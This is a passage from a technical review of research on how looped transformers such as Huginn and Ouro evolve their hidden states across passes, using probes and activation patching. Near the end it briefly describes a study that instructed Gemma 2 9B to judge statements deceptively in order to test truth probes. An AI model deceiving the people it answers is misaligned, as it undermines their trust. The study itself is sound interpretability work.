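Even for the other models, ρ(A) accounts for only part of the update. If a is 0.5 but R adds a slope of 0.7, the total slope is 1.2 and small differences between states grow. Huang and colleagues use the fuller condition, which applies to the Jacobian of the whole pass at the fixed point. In the two-layer example, that Jacobian is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

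A controlled experiment gives better evidence that A matters. Blayney and colleagues trained versions of the 140-million-parameter Parcae model in which a single number, ρ, replaced A. They set ρ to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0, drew the number of training passes at random with a mean of 8 and a maximum of 16, and tested the models with up to 128 passes. At ρ = 1.0, the state kept growing and the model became worse at predicting text beyond pass 16, so a test within the trained range could miss the problem. At ρ = 0.25, the state's size and the predictions stayed steady, and each pass kept the same attention pattern.

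Training also affects how well a model handles extra passes. Huang and colleagues trained two models with five passes each, then ran them for 64. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by over 25 percent in the model trained by backpropagating through all five passes, but by at most 2 percent in the one trained by backpropagating through only the last two. This is plausibly because full backpropagation can tune the first pass to prepare for the fifth, while the shorter version mainly trains the core to improve whatever state it receives. Huginn's training similarly backpropagated through only the last eight passes.

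### When cosine similarity suggests convergence

In one of the untrained designs without injection, the states grew without limit, so each new step changed their direction less and less. The design therefore seemed to converge when Blayney and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two states.

A state could be (10, 1) after one pass, (11, 1) after the next, and keep moving by 1 on every later pass. The cosine similarity between the first two states is 0.99996, but a plot of the state's length would clearly show the movement.

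Training may do little to prevent such growth. The final normalisation gives h and 2h the same token scores, so the loss is the same for both. Sharma and Vu, in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026), found that about one part in a hundred million of the training signal at the readout concerned the state's size with normalisation, and about one in a hundred without it. When they rescaled each state to the length it had after pass 1, the predictions barely got worse, so most of the growth was not useful.

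### Orbits and drifting paths

For some tokens, Huginn's state doesn't appear to settle. Geiping and colleagues plotted the paths of selected tokens using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Many paths ended at a fixed point, but others orbited, including that of the "3" in a word problem about a 3-egg omelette. Others, which they call sliders, drifted steadily in one direction, as the word "wrong" did in an unsafe question that the model refused to answer.

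Unlike the alternation in the two-layer example, an orbit is visible even when we record only one state per pass. If a whole pass computes f(x) = 3 − x, a state that starts at 1 becomes 2, then 1, then 2 again, and so on. The function has a fixed point at 1.5, but the state never approaches it. For one prompt, Blayney and colleagues also plotted the states inside the core, and the state at each layer followed its own orbit. The unrolled stack then contains a short cycle through the layers and a longer one across passes.

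Geiping and colleagues suggest that orbits might help with arithmetic and that sliders might count passes. No experiment that alters the path and checks the answer supports either idea.

To find out how common these paths are, Blayney and colleagues classified every token in the GSM8K test set after 128 passes:

| Model and system prompt | Tokens without a fixed point |
|---|---|
| Huginn, none | 0.02% |
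| Huginn, short maths instruction | 0.01% |
| Huginn, long description of its character | 0.14% |
| Huginn, padding of the same length | 0.05% |
| Retrofitted Llama, any of these | 0.00% |

The long description is the prompt Geiping and colleagues used for their orbit plots. Padding of the same length had less effect, so the wording matters as well as the length.

Orbits are probably less rare than these figures suggest. The classifier labels a token as settled if at least 90 percent of its states have a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with the last one, so a state could keep circling within 18 degrees of its final direction and still count as settled. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by eye and say that the exact percentages depend on them, although the paths were rare under every setting they tried. GSM8K also contains only maths problems, whereas the slider came from an unsafe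 question.

The plots can mislead because an apparent orbit may also be drifting in a direction they don't show, just as a spiral staircase looks like a circle from above. Geiping and colleagues reduce this risk by showing six directions, but a Huginn state has 5,280. Distances in the full space are a better test of whether a path returns to its starting point.

### Small steps inside a loop, large jumps between loops

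*Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà, 2025) studied a 12-layer network similar to GPT-2 with three separate loops. Layer 4 formed the first loop, layers 5 and 6 together formed the second, and layer 7 formed the third. Within each loop, the state's steps shrank rapidly over the first 5 to 10 passes. The state changed much more when it moved from one loop to the next.

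Pappone and colleagues compare the two movements with a drift-to-loop ratio, which divides the jump between loops by the average step inside the earlier loop. If the steps are 4, 2, 1 and 1, their average is 2, so a jump of 20 gives a ratio of 10. They found ratios well above 1 and concluded that loops make fine adjustments while moving to new layers makes coarser changes.

The size of the ratio is hard to interpret. Running a settled loop for longer adds tiny steps to the average, which raises the ratio even if the jump stays the same. Each loop also starts with fresh random noise, which could account for part of the jump. The evidence comes from one small model, and Huginn and Ouro have no second loop to jump to.

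Pappone and colleagues also describe successive steps as increasingly orthogonal (closer to right angles) during training. In the later stages, the cosine between successive steps settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, an angle of 49 to 60 degrees, so the path bends but each step still continues largely in the direction of the one before.

They use this bending in a rule that stops early once the difference between successive steps, ‖Δᵢ − Δᵢ₋₁‖, is small twice in a row. This rule kept prediction quality almost unchanged at thresholds where a rule based on step size made predictions much worse. Part of the advantage may come from stopping later. If the cosine between successive steps is 0.5 and each step is half as long as the last, the difference is 1.7 times the current step, so it takes longer to fall below the same threshold.

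### How often tokens settle, and the gap between the Ouro models

Olszowiec and colleagues' test for settling compares the last third of each token's steps with the first third, with a threshold of a quarter. The results for their eight models varied widely:

| Model | Tokens that settle |
|---|---|
| Huginn, Parcae, retrofitted OLMo 2 | 98–100% |
| LoopUS | 100% |
| Ouro 2.6B | 93–96% |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking | 86–92% |
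| Ouro 1.4B Thinking | 40–62% |
| Ouro 1.4B | 10–19% |

A loop can settle without input injection, as LoopUS does. Olszowiec and colleagues point to a gate in LoopUS that smooths each update.

A token is more likely to count as settled when the model runs for more passes. If each step were 75 percent as long as the one before, the last third of the steps over Huginn's 16 passes would average about 6 percent of the length of the first third, and the token would count as settled. Ouro ran for only six passes, so the first and last thirds contain one step each. At the same rate of shrinkage, the fifth step would be 32 percent as long as the first, and the token would count as drifting. Ouro's last step also comes after the four passes used in training.

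Both Ouro sizes ran for six passes, so none of this explains the gap between them. One difference is that a pass of the larger model covers 48 layers instead of 24. Zhu and colleagues built the larger model by duplicating the smaller model's layers partway through training, so one of its passes resembles two passes of the smaller model.

Longer passes probably explain only part of the gap between the two models. In Ouro 1.4B, the last step was about half as long as the first. If its steps shrink at a constant rate, doubling the number of layers per pass would reduce that ratio to a quarter, right at the threshold. The larger model's ratio was lower still, at 15 percent or less. The rest of the gap may come from the additional training or from the duplicated layers learning different roles.

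### Beyond the trained number of passes

The larger Ouro model's high settling rate doesn't protect it over longer runs. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers*, tested both sizes with 4, 8 and 16 passes, and also tested versions with a small added module that corrects each update:

| Test | Ouro 1.4B at 4 / 8 / 16 passes | Ouro 2.6B at 4 / 8 / 16 passes | Ouro 1.4B with correction |
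|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 81.6 / 79.0 / 57.7 | 83.2 / 83.0 / 60.2 | 81.3 / 81.3 / 81.3 |
| MMLU | 68.3 / 64.6 / 53.1 | 73.7 / 70.7 / 65.2 | 65.7 / 65.9 / 65.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 44.0 / 35.8 / 16.7 | 53.1 / 48.9 / 35.6 | 43.4 / 43.5 / 43.4 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 71.8 / 69.4 / 65.6 | 76.1 / 75.0 / 72.2 | 71.0 / 71.4 / 72.0 |

Liu and colleagues propose two causes for the decline. The first pass makes such a large update that later passes can't repair a mistake, and small movements on late passes push correct states towards wrong answers. Their plots support the claim that the early steps are large, although the plots of individual paths use t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but doesn't preserve distances.

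The correction leaves Ouro's weights unchanged. It limits the longest steps, adjusts their direction and sets a multiplier between 0 and 2 for each token on each pass. Liu and colleagues trained the correction on mathematics problems with 2 to 16 passes. Without the limit on long steps, the corrected smaller model still scored 73.0 on GSM8K at 32 passes, compared with 72.1 at 4. With the multiplier alone, its score stayed between 40 and 46. With the direction adjustment alone, its score reached 54.1 at 8 passes and fell to 0.5 at 32.

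Controlling the updates therefore prevents the decline, which supports the idea that late drift causes it. But steady scores don't show that the model uses its extra passes. On most of the tests, the results at 4 and 16 passes are almost identical, as they would be if later passes changed very little.

Ouro applies normalisation at the end of every pass. In *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) removed it from all passes but the last, which left the final readout unchanged. At four passes, the accuracy of Ouro 2.6B on a yes-or-no task about logic circuits fell from 64 percent to zero. This was below the 50 percent expected from guessing because the model no longer gave either of the permitted answers.

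The states' length never exceeded about twice its value after one pass, so runaway growth was not the explanation. A linear probe couldn't recover the answers from the states either, so the change had damaged the computation as well as the readout.

Normalisation isn't necessary in a model that trains without it. Viakhirev and colleagues trained 16 small models with normalisation between passes and 16 without, all for four passes on the circuit task. Their average accuracy, in percent, was:

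| Passes at test time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With normalisation | 49.2 | 71.3 | 96.3 | 77.2 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
| Without | 79.0 | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.1 | 93.2 |

Viakhirev and colleagues conclude that a model has to run with the same kind of loop it had in training, but that this isn't enough to make extra passes useful. The models without normalisation performed better even though their states grew almost fivefold. The researchers suggest that this growth makes each update smaller relative to the state, so the state's direction settles. Normalisation resets the state's length and keeps the updates relatively large. They did not measure the updates, so this explanation is untested.

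In the Parcae experiment, by contrast, the model with growing states got worse. The two experiments used different tasks and designs, and together they suggest that growth alone doesn't determine whether extra passes work. The circuit models had only 19 million parameters, and Geiping and colleagues found that normalisation choices that hardly mattered in small models became important in larger ones.

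Viakhirev and colleagues also counted how often each released model calls its normalisation steps. They found that Huginn applies its final normalisation once per run rather than once per pass, whereas Geiping and colleagues describe a normalisation at the end of the core. Anyone comparing Huginn's states between passes should check which version of the code produced them.

### Settling on a wrong answer

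A state can reach a true fixed point and still lead to a wrong answer. Huginn's state settles for at least 98 percent of the tokens the model writes, yet it still gets most GSM8K problems wrong.

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) shows how this can happen in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small recurrent network for solving puzzles. For one puzzle, the model had two fixed points that attracted nearby states, one correct and one wrong. States that started closer to the correct one reached it within one or two steps, while those that started closer to the wrong one stayed there for a long time, and some never left. The state stops moving in both cases, so step size alone would not distinguish them.

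*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) reports wrong fixed points in other small networks and a way to remove them by changing the input signal. Removing one didn't guarantee a correct answer, because the state often moved to another wrong fixed point.

A model can also settle quickly because its loop has little left to compute. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes Attractor Models, which are explicitly trained so that the loop solves for a fixed point. They converge faster than ordinary looped models. But with no loop steps, the 140-million-parameter version already predicts text at least as well as a Parcae model of the same size does with eight passes.

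## Whether each pass performs one step of an algorithm

Many programs solve a problem by repeating one step, such as following a link or adding the next number. A looped transformer could do the same, performing one step per pass. It could also spread its work over the unrolled stack as an ordinary deep network does, with no fixed relation between passes and steps.

Measurements of a settled state can't distinguish these possibilities. As Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026), skipping a pass at a fixed point does no harm and successive passes look alike, however the model reached that point. Researchers therefore have to look for steps in the passes before the state settles.

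### What the architecture allows

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) proved that one pass can replace one written reasoning step. If an ordinary transformer reads n tokens and writes m tokens of chain of thought, a looped transformer with a core only a few layers deeper can give the same output after m passes. Its input is the same n tokens followed by m blank ones. On each pass, attention copies the result at the previous position into the next blank. The MLP then converts that result to the embedding of a single token, as if the model had written the token and read it back. A counter in the hidden state keeps the positions already filled from changing.

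The proof specifies the weights directly, so it shows that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them. The architecture also allows very different solutions. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a one-layer core can combine n operations in about log₂ n passes, so 32 operations take about 5 passes instead of 32. They also proved that a sufficiently wide one-layer core can imitate a stack of different layers, computing a different one on each pass. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which of these a trained model does.

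### Why the intermediate answers must be known

Such experiments are hard to interpret on natural text because there is no record of the correct state after each step. A model that completes "The capital of the country famous for sushi is" might first identify Japan and then recall its capital, or it might have learned a direct association between sushi and Tokyo. If the lens never shows Japan, the lens may have missed it or the model may have answered without it.

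Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, avoided this problem with an artificial task. Each prompt lists the links of a cycle of 16 numbered nodes in shuffled order, then gives a starting node and a number H. The model must name the node H links after the start. If the cycle contains 3 → 11 → 6 → 2 → 9, the start is 3 and H = 4, then the answer is 9 and the intermediate nodes are 11, 6 and 2. There are over a trillion possible cycles, so a model can't memorise them. The training loss used only the last layer's output and did not include the intermediate nodes as targets.

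Following 12 links forward round a 16-node cycle leads to the same node as following 4 backward, so a model could take the shorter route. Sesodia and colleagues tested whether one looped model does this. At H = 12, all twelve nodes on the forward route were clearly readable from the model's states, but the three intermediate nodes on the backward route were not.

### A looped core against 32 separate layers

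Sesodia and colleagues compared a looped model, which runs a 4-layer core for 8 passes, with an untied network of 32 layers. Both execute 32 layers, but the looped model has 3.2 million parameters and the untied one has 25.7 million. They trained each model from several random starting points, called seeds, and counted a seed as successful if it reached 80 percent accuracy at every distance from 1 to 15 links.

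The result depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each training update moves the weights:

| Learning rate | Looped, 4 layers × 8 passes | Untied, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 seeds | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.001, with an extra loss at layers 8, 16 and 24 | not tested | 2 of 5 |

The untied network can therefore learn to solve the task, but under a narrower range of conditions. At 0.0003 the difference is a single seed, which could easily be chance. On cycles of 32 nodes, one looped seed learned to follow up to six links, another learned to follow one, and the third learned to follow none. All three untied seeds learned to follow one.

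Success depended on both the number of passes and the total depth. At the highest learning rate and with 32 layer executions in total, cores of 2, 4 and 8 layers succeeded in at least four of five seeds, but a 16-layer core run twice never succeeded.

The two setups differed in two ways besides weight sharing. First, the looped model received a learned vector at the start of each pass that identified the pass. Training without this vector still succeeded in three of four seeds, so it isn't essential. Second, the looped model began training with the output matrices of its attention and MLP blocks set to zero, so that every layer initially left its input unchanged, while the untied network had an ordinary random start. Starting from zero is a known way to make deep stacks easier to train, and it might have helped the untied network at the learning rate where it failed. Until someone tests that,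 the 5-to-0 result can't be attributed to weight sharing alone.

In other tasks, looping only matched an untied network of equal depth. Saunshi and colleagues trained models to add up to 32 three-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. On sums of 32 numbers, a one-layer core run 12 times got 99.6 percent right, a 12-layer untied network got 100 percent, and a single layer run once got none right.

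Looping has a clearer advantage when the facts are stored in the weights instead of the prompt. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40,000 facts about invented entities and on questions that chained two facts. They left 5 percent of the facts out of the training questions, then tested the models on questions that combined those facts. A 4-layer core run twice learned to answer them, but an 8-layer untied network never did, however long it trained.

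The logit lens showed that the untied network found the intermediate entity but could not take the second step. Kohli and colleagues explain that nothing in training pushed the network to store the facts for that step in its deeper layers, where it needed them. A looped model runs the same layers again, so a fact it can look up on one pass is also available on the next.

### Probes and their controls

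To find out where each node of the cycle appears, Sesodia and colleagues used linear probes. A linear probe takes a hidden state h and computes a score for each possible label,

scores = W · h + b

where W is a matrix and b a vector, both fitted to examples with known labels. The probe's prediction is the label with the highest score. Unlike the logit lens, a probe can find information that the model stores in a form unlike its output tokens.

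This flexibility can also mislead, because a probe with many adjustable numbers may score well by fitting accidents in the data. Sesodia and colleagues therefore fitted a second probe to each set of states after shuffling the labels, which removes any real connection between state and node. They defined selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies on new prompts:

selectivity = accuracy with real labels − accuracy with shuffled labels

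If the real probe is right 90 percent of the time and the shuffled one 7 percent, selectivity is 0.83. The study counted a node as decodable at any layer where its selectivity was at least 0.5, and defined the node's onset as the first such layer.

They fitted a separate probe for every layer and every node along the route, reading the token position just before the answer. They trained the probes on 4,000 prompts and tested them on 1,000 others, with no cycle appearing in both sets. Some measurements, including those on the untied networks that failed the task, came from an earlier split that allowed such overlap. Overlap can only make a node look more decodable than it is, so it doesn't explain why the probes found at most the first node in those networks. The shuffled probes never exceeded 19 percent accuracy, and probes on an untrained model performed at chance.

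### A staircase and a late burst

In the looped model, the nodes became decodable one after another, a few layers apart. In the untied network nothing was decodable for most of the stack, and then the whole route appeared within a few layers. These are the onsets for one seed of each model at H = 4, both trained at the learning rate of 0.0003 and with layers counted from 1:

| Node on the route | Looped model | Untied network |
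|---|---|---|
| First | layer 7 (pass 2) | layer 26 |
| Second | layer 12 (pass 3) | layer 28 |
| Third | layer 16 (pass 4) | layer 29 |
| Fourth (the answer) | layer 20 (pass 5) | layer 30 |

The looped model's onsets form a staircase when plotted by depth and position on the route. After a slow start, this seed advanced one node per pass and had three passes left over. The other looped seeds were less regular. One reached the four nodes at layers 8, 13, 20 and 24, so it needed two passes for one of its steps.

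The untied network may have been processing the listed links during the 25 layers before its late burst, for example by joining pairs of links into longer jumps. The probes read only one token position, so they would have missed this work at other positions. A staircase can also appear without shared weights. With the extra loss at layers 8, 16 and 24, one untied seed produced onsets at layers 10, 17, 22 and 24.

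### Fewer passes, more steps in each

The number of nodes per pass changed with the number of passes in training. Sesodia and colleagues examined routes of eight links in three looped models, each executing 32 layers in total:

- With a 2-layer core and 16 passes, two of three seeds advanced about one node per pass and finished by pass 12. No new node became decodable in the spare passes.
- With a 4-layer core and 8 passes, the model took about two passes over its first step and later fitted two steps into one pass, finishing by pass 8.
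- With an 8-layer core and 4 passes, the model made several steps within a pass and reached the answer on the fourth.

Sesodia and colleagues conclude that the model adapts its steps to the number of passes available. But the size of the core changed along with the number of passes, and an 8-layer core has more room for several steps within a pass. In the unrolled stack, all three models needed roughly three or four layer executions per link, so the virtual layer may be a better unit than the pass for measuring the work.

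Zhang and colleagues separated the two factors by keeping the core at two layers and changing only the number of passes. In their tasks, the input is a list of rearrangements of a few objects. At every position, the model must output the combined effect of the rearrangements so far, so each position has a known correct answer. For example, if the first two rearrangements both swap objects 1 and 2, the correct output at position 2 is the original order.

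For each position, Zhang and colleagues found the pass at which the output became final, as Olszowiec and colleagues did for language models. In this task, though, the correct answers are known and the researchers can vary the length of the problem. The number of passes needed would grow with the logarithm of the length if the model combined the rearrangements in pairs, but in proportion to the length if it worked through them in order.

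The trained models worked in order. On each pass, the stretch of correct answers extended to the right by a constant number of positions. Zhang and colleagues call its leading edge a frontier, and its speed closely matched the lowest speed that would finish the list within the passes given in training. For rearrangements of four objects, the results were:

| Passes in training for a list of length n | Speed needed to finish | Measured speed |
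|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 positions per pass | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

The speed is v ≈ n / T, where T is the number of passes in training. However, on a harder set of 60 rearrangements of five objects, models that needed a speed of 4 reached only about 2.5. The rule also failed on parity, where the model tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. There, the speed never fell below about 1, however many passes were available.

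To check that the frontier was more than a pattern in the readouts, Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position after one pass and let the model continue. The damage spread only to later positions that the frontier had not yet passed. The boundary between damaged and undamaged positions moved at the measured speed.

They also changed the speed of models that had already learned the task. Some models moved one position per pass, and retraining these with far fewer passes raised their speed to 2.0 positions per pass on the 60 rearrangements and 2.4 on the four-object task. Retraining the faster four-object models with more passes lowered their speed from 2.4 to 1.2. This worked in every seed they tried, although only 8 of 22 seeds had learned the harder task from scratch.

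The frontier also explains when extra passes help. One group of models was trained with about 8 passes for lists of length 32. Their frontier moved two positions per pass, so it needed 16 passes to reach the end of the list. Their average accuracy was 69 percent with 8 passes, 97 percent with 16 and 78 percent with 48. The increase from 8 to 16 gave the frontier enough passes to get there, but later passes made some correct answers wrong.

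### What training selects

Those models had about eight passes, enough in principle for a faster method that combines the rearrangements in pairs and takes five passes for a list of 32. They still learned the slower frontier, which left late positions wrong at the end of the loop. Giving the models explicit position numbers, which the pairwise method needs, didn't change this. So the fact that an architecture can implement an efficient method is weak evidence that training will produce it.

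Zhang and colleagues are careful about the reverse claim, that training is biased toward the slowest frontier that still solves the task. Showing such a bias would require finding faster solutions that are equally easy to learn, and they didn't search for any.

They also tested how much weight sharing contributes, using models that executed 12 layers with between one and 12 sets of weights. On four-object lists twice as long as those in training, a fully shared model got 21 percent of positions right, and a fully untied one with about ten times as many parameters got 26 percent. When they narrowed the untied model to match the shared model's parameter count, its score fell to 15 percent. The result of comparing looped and untied models therefore depends on whether the researcher matches only depth or parameters as well.

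Even a trained model can vary in how many steps it performs per pass. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) found a model that advanced mainly one node per pass on one walk and two on another.

### Does the model use the nodes?

A probe shows that a state contains a node, but the model might never use it. Sesodia and colleagues used activation patching to test whether it does. They ran the looped model on two prompts that described the same cycle but started from different nodes. After a chosen pass, they copied the states at the last position before the answer and at the answer's first digit from one run, the donor, into the other, the receiver. The receiver's remaining passes then ran as usual.

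If those states determine where the model is on its route, the receiver should finish the donor's route, and it did. On six-link questions, the receiver always gave the donor's answer when the patch came after pass 2 or later in two of the three main seeds, and after pass 6 in the third. An untrained model gave neither prompt's answer.

This shows that the copied states determine which route the model completes. It doesn't show that the model takes the current node from them and looks up the next link, because they may also contain the donor's starting node or even its final answer. A stricter test uses a donor with the same starting node but a different cycle. Suppose the donor's state has reached node 5. If the model uses only the current node, the receiver should continue from 5 along its own cycle. The model gave such answers more often than chance in only one of five seeds, and in that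 seed the rate was just 19 percent, compared with 6 percent by chance. So there is good evidence that the model uses the staircase, but only weak evidence that each pass applies a separate "find the next link" operation.

### Two ways to carry the running answer

A similar strict test succeeded in another model. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studied two small looped models with 3-layer cores. Each prompt gave a made-up starting entity and a list of made-up relations, analogous to "mother of" or "employer of". The models had to apply the relations in order and name the final entity. The training prompts listed up to 11 relations.

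The two models were based on different earlier designs. One used input injection and was trained with a number of passes that matched the length of the prompt. The other had no input injection and ran for a random number of passes between 2 and 8, as in Kohli and colleagues' work. They also differed in normalisation and in where they gave the answer, so it's unclear from the comparison which design choice caused which behaviour.

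In the model with matched passes, each pass performed the next step on the current entity. The running answer stayed at a marker at the end of the prompt. On each pass, attention from the marker moved to the next relation in the list, and the logit lens showed the next entity at the marker. Liang and colleagues then replaced the marker's state with one from a different prompt at the same pass. The model applied the original prompt's next relation to the other prompt's entity in 100 percent of cases at the fifth relation and 95.2 percent at the fourteenth, which was beyond the training range.

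In the model with random passes, the running answer moved along the prompt by one or two positions per pass. The entity after three relations became readable at the position of the third relation, the entity after four at the fourth, and so on. Liang and colleagues tested this on prompts with 14 relations, using a donor prompt with the same relations but a different starting entity. They copied the donor's states at position 5 into the original run and kept them there for all the remaining passes. The model then gave the donor's final answer in 73.4 percent of cases. Without the intervention, it answered correctly in 85.9 percent.

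Both models fit the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found. A model with one pass per input token learned to apply one relation per pass, while a model that had to apply up to 11 relations in at most 8 passes learned to apply them at a faster rate.

### Marking an input as ready or used

The model with the fixed marker has no input that tells it which pass it is on, yet it selects a different relation each time. Liang and colleagues found that the states at the relation positions keep track of this. They compared each relation's state on the pass that normally uses it with its state two passes later. If d is the difference between the "ready" and "used" states, and d̄ is its average over prompts and positions, they defined a direction

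v = (average length of d) × d̄ / ‖d̄‖

so v points along the average difference and has the length of a typical one.

They then tested this direction, calculated from the fifth to the eleventh relations, on the fourteenth relation of longer prompts. The model normally found the right entity at that step in 93.8 percent of cases. Accuracy fell to 9.4 percent when they replaced the relation's ready state with its used state, which changed only the mark that the relation was still to be used, not the relation itself. Adding v to the used state restored accuracy to 93.8 percent, whereas adding a random vector of the same length left it at 9.4. After a similar replacement at the sixth relation, attention moved to the seventh, as if the model had already dealt with the sixth.

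The other model shows a similar difference between new and old results. Five passes after an entity first became readable, the logit lens still decoded it correctly in 96.9 percent of cases. But when Liang and colleagues placed that older state at the frontier, the probability of the correct next entity peaked at only 0.038, compared with 0.650 for the new state. Adding the average difference between new and old states raised the old state's peak to 0.698. All methods that read hidden states therefore share a limitation, since a value can be easy to decode but in a form the next pass can't use.

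### Why long chains fail

Both models became inaccurate on longer chains. With the fixed marker, accuracy on the final answer was 100 percent for 11 relations, 70.3 percent for 19 and 1.6 percent for 29. The marker can attend to the whole prompt, and the extra relations disturbed its state even at steps that the short and long prompts shared. When Liang and colleagues replaced the marker's state in the 29-relation run with the state from the matching 19-relation run, accuracy over steps 12 to 19 rose from 5.5 to 83.6 percent. The difference between ready and used states also shrank at later relations, from 28.0 at the eleventh to 9.1 at the twenty-third.

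In the model with the moving answer, the entities became less distinct at later relations. The highest probability of the correct entity averaged 0.982 at the fifth relation and 0.713 at the sixteenth. More passes didn't fix this. On 19 relations, accuracy peaked at 40.6 percent with 15 passes and fell to 23.4 percent with 30.

Small errors accumulate when nothing corrects them. If each step fails with probability h, the chance of completing K steps without an error is (1 − h)ᴷ. A failure rate of 2 percent would give 80 percent success over 11 steps and 56 percent over 29. The models' accuracy fell much faster, so the failure rate must have risen with length. The models also rarely recovered from errors. The fixed-marker model made an intermediate error in 21 runs on 19 relations. Only one of those runs ended with the right answer, and none returned to the correct route and stayed there.

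Kohli and colleagues found that training affects how long a chain of facts a model can follow. They trained each model with a fixed number of passes on chains of up to 12 facts, then allowed more passes at test time. The model trained with 6 passes could follow chains of up to 14 facts, and the one trained with 8 could follow chains of up to 19.

### Right answers without every step

A model can also solve long chains without working out every intermediate value. Liang and colleagues included a task in which each step multiplies the running value by an input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. Suppose the fixed number is 50 and the next input is 10. A running value of 3 gives 31, and a running value of 8 gives 81, which leaves a remainder of 31. The model can therefore compute the next value without determining whether the current one is 3 or 8.

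With 50 as the fixed number, the fixed-marker model solved chains longer than any in training, although the correct intermediate values were hard to read until the last few steps. This shortcut is unavailable with 11, a prime, because different values stay different when multiplied by any number from 1 to 10. The model still solved longer chains with 11, and its intermediate values were readable at almost every step. It also solved longer chains for all five non-prime numbers tested, but not for the other two primes, 19 and 29.

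Merging values can't explain every missing step. In Sesodia and colleagues' cycle task, different nodes always lead to different nodes, so no information becomes irrelevant. Yet one model with a 2-layer core correctly answered 99 percent of eight-link questions, even though a linear probe could never decode the second to seventh nodes. The model may have followed several links at once, or stored the nodes in a form the probe can't read.

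### From small models to language models

All the models with clear steps are small, with at most about 26 million parameters, and were trained on problems that require repeating the same kind of step. Huginn and Ouro were trained on general text, where predicting a word may require a single fact, a long calculation or little more than grammar.

Sesodia and colleagues suggest two reasons why Lu and colleagues found no clear hidden chain of thought in Huginn. The first is that Lu and colleagues used lenses but no probes. In the cycle task, the logit lens showed the successive nodes in only one seed for each number of passes, while probes detected them in most seeds. The second is that Huginn's training varied the number of passes and sent the error signal back through only the last eight. The varying number of passes can't be the whole explanation, because Liang and colleagues' model with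 the moving answer was also trained that way and still learned to work in order. The difference in training data seems at least as important.

Some evidence suggests that looping helps language models with multi-step problems too. Saunshi and colleagues trained models on 250 billion tokens of general text and compared a 12-layer core run twice with a 24-layer untied network of about a billion parameters. The looped model was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40, and at recalling facts, scoring 9.3 percent against 11.2 percent. It was better at mathematical word problems, scoring 34.3 percent against 29.3 percent. These scores don't show what each of the two passes did.

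If Huginn can follow a short cycle listed in its prompt, probing it at every virtual layer while it does so would be a more direct test.

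## Changing a state at one pass

Even if a probe found every node of a cycle in Huginn's states, Huginn might not be using them. Suppose a state holds two copies of a number and the next layer reads only the first. A probe can recover the number from either copy, but only changing the state shows that the output depends on the first copy and not the second.

### Readable states and used states

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary language model. They told the model to judge factual statements deceptively and split its states into features, directions that each tend to represent one property. They then ranked the features by their weight in a probe for truth and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing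 16 shared features changed 13 percent of the answers. Removing 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random ones changed 1 percent.

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the states at the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from these positions, but replacing the states no longer affected the answer.

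In a looped model, a state can also become readable before later computation can rely on it. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer core to simulate small machines. Each prompt gave a machine's rules, its starting state and a list of 32 inputs, each of which moved the machine to a new state. The model ran for 32 passes. One more state became readable on each pass, so the state after input 8 became readable at position 8 on pass 8.

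To test whether the model used these results, Zhou and colleagues copied the vector at position 8 after pass 8 from one run into another. The two runs had the same machine and the same inputs after position 8 but different inputs before it. In ten trained models, the altered run exactly followed the other run's route up to position 32 in all 237 pairs where the two routes differed. As a control, they copied a vector back into its own run, which changed nothing.

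Holding each position's vector fixed from the pass on which its answer first became readable reduced accuracy on the last position from 100 percent to between 4 and 6 percent, even in models trained in ways that kept answers readable for many more passes. Fixing the vectors four passes later did not lower accuracy. The vector at position 8 therefore contains enough to determine the rest of the route, but only if the model can keep updating it for a few more passes. A released recurrent network for solving mazes behaved similarly, solving none of 32 mazes with immediate fixing and all of them with a delay of four passes. A rule that stops computing a token as soon as its answer appears could reduce accuracy in the same way.

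### Altering one run of a layer

Changing a layer's stored weights in a looped model affects every pass, but in the unrolled stack a state can be changed at just one. Layer 26 of the larger Ouro model runs as virtual layers 26, 74, 122 and 170, and Wang and Reid's hooks can alter the output of virtual layer 74 alone, on the second pass. The layer then runs normally on passes 3 and 4, on whatever input reaches it.

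To write or remove a concept, they first need a direction for it. They take the token's row of the output matrix, u, and carry it back through the average Jacobian, J, of a nearby lens target:

d = Jᵀu / ‖Jᵀu‖

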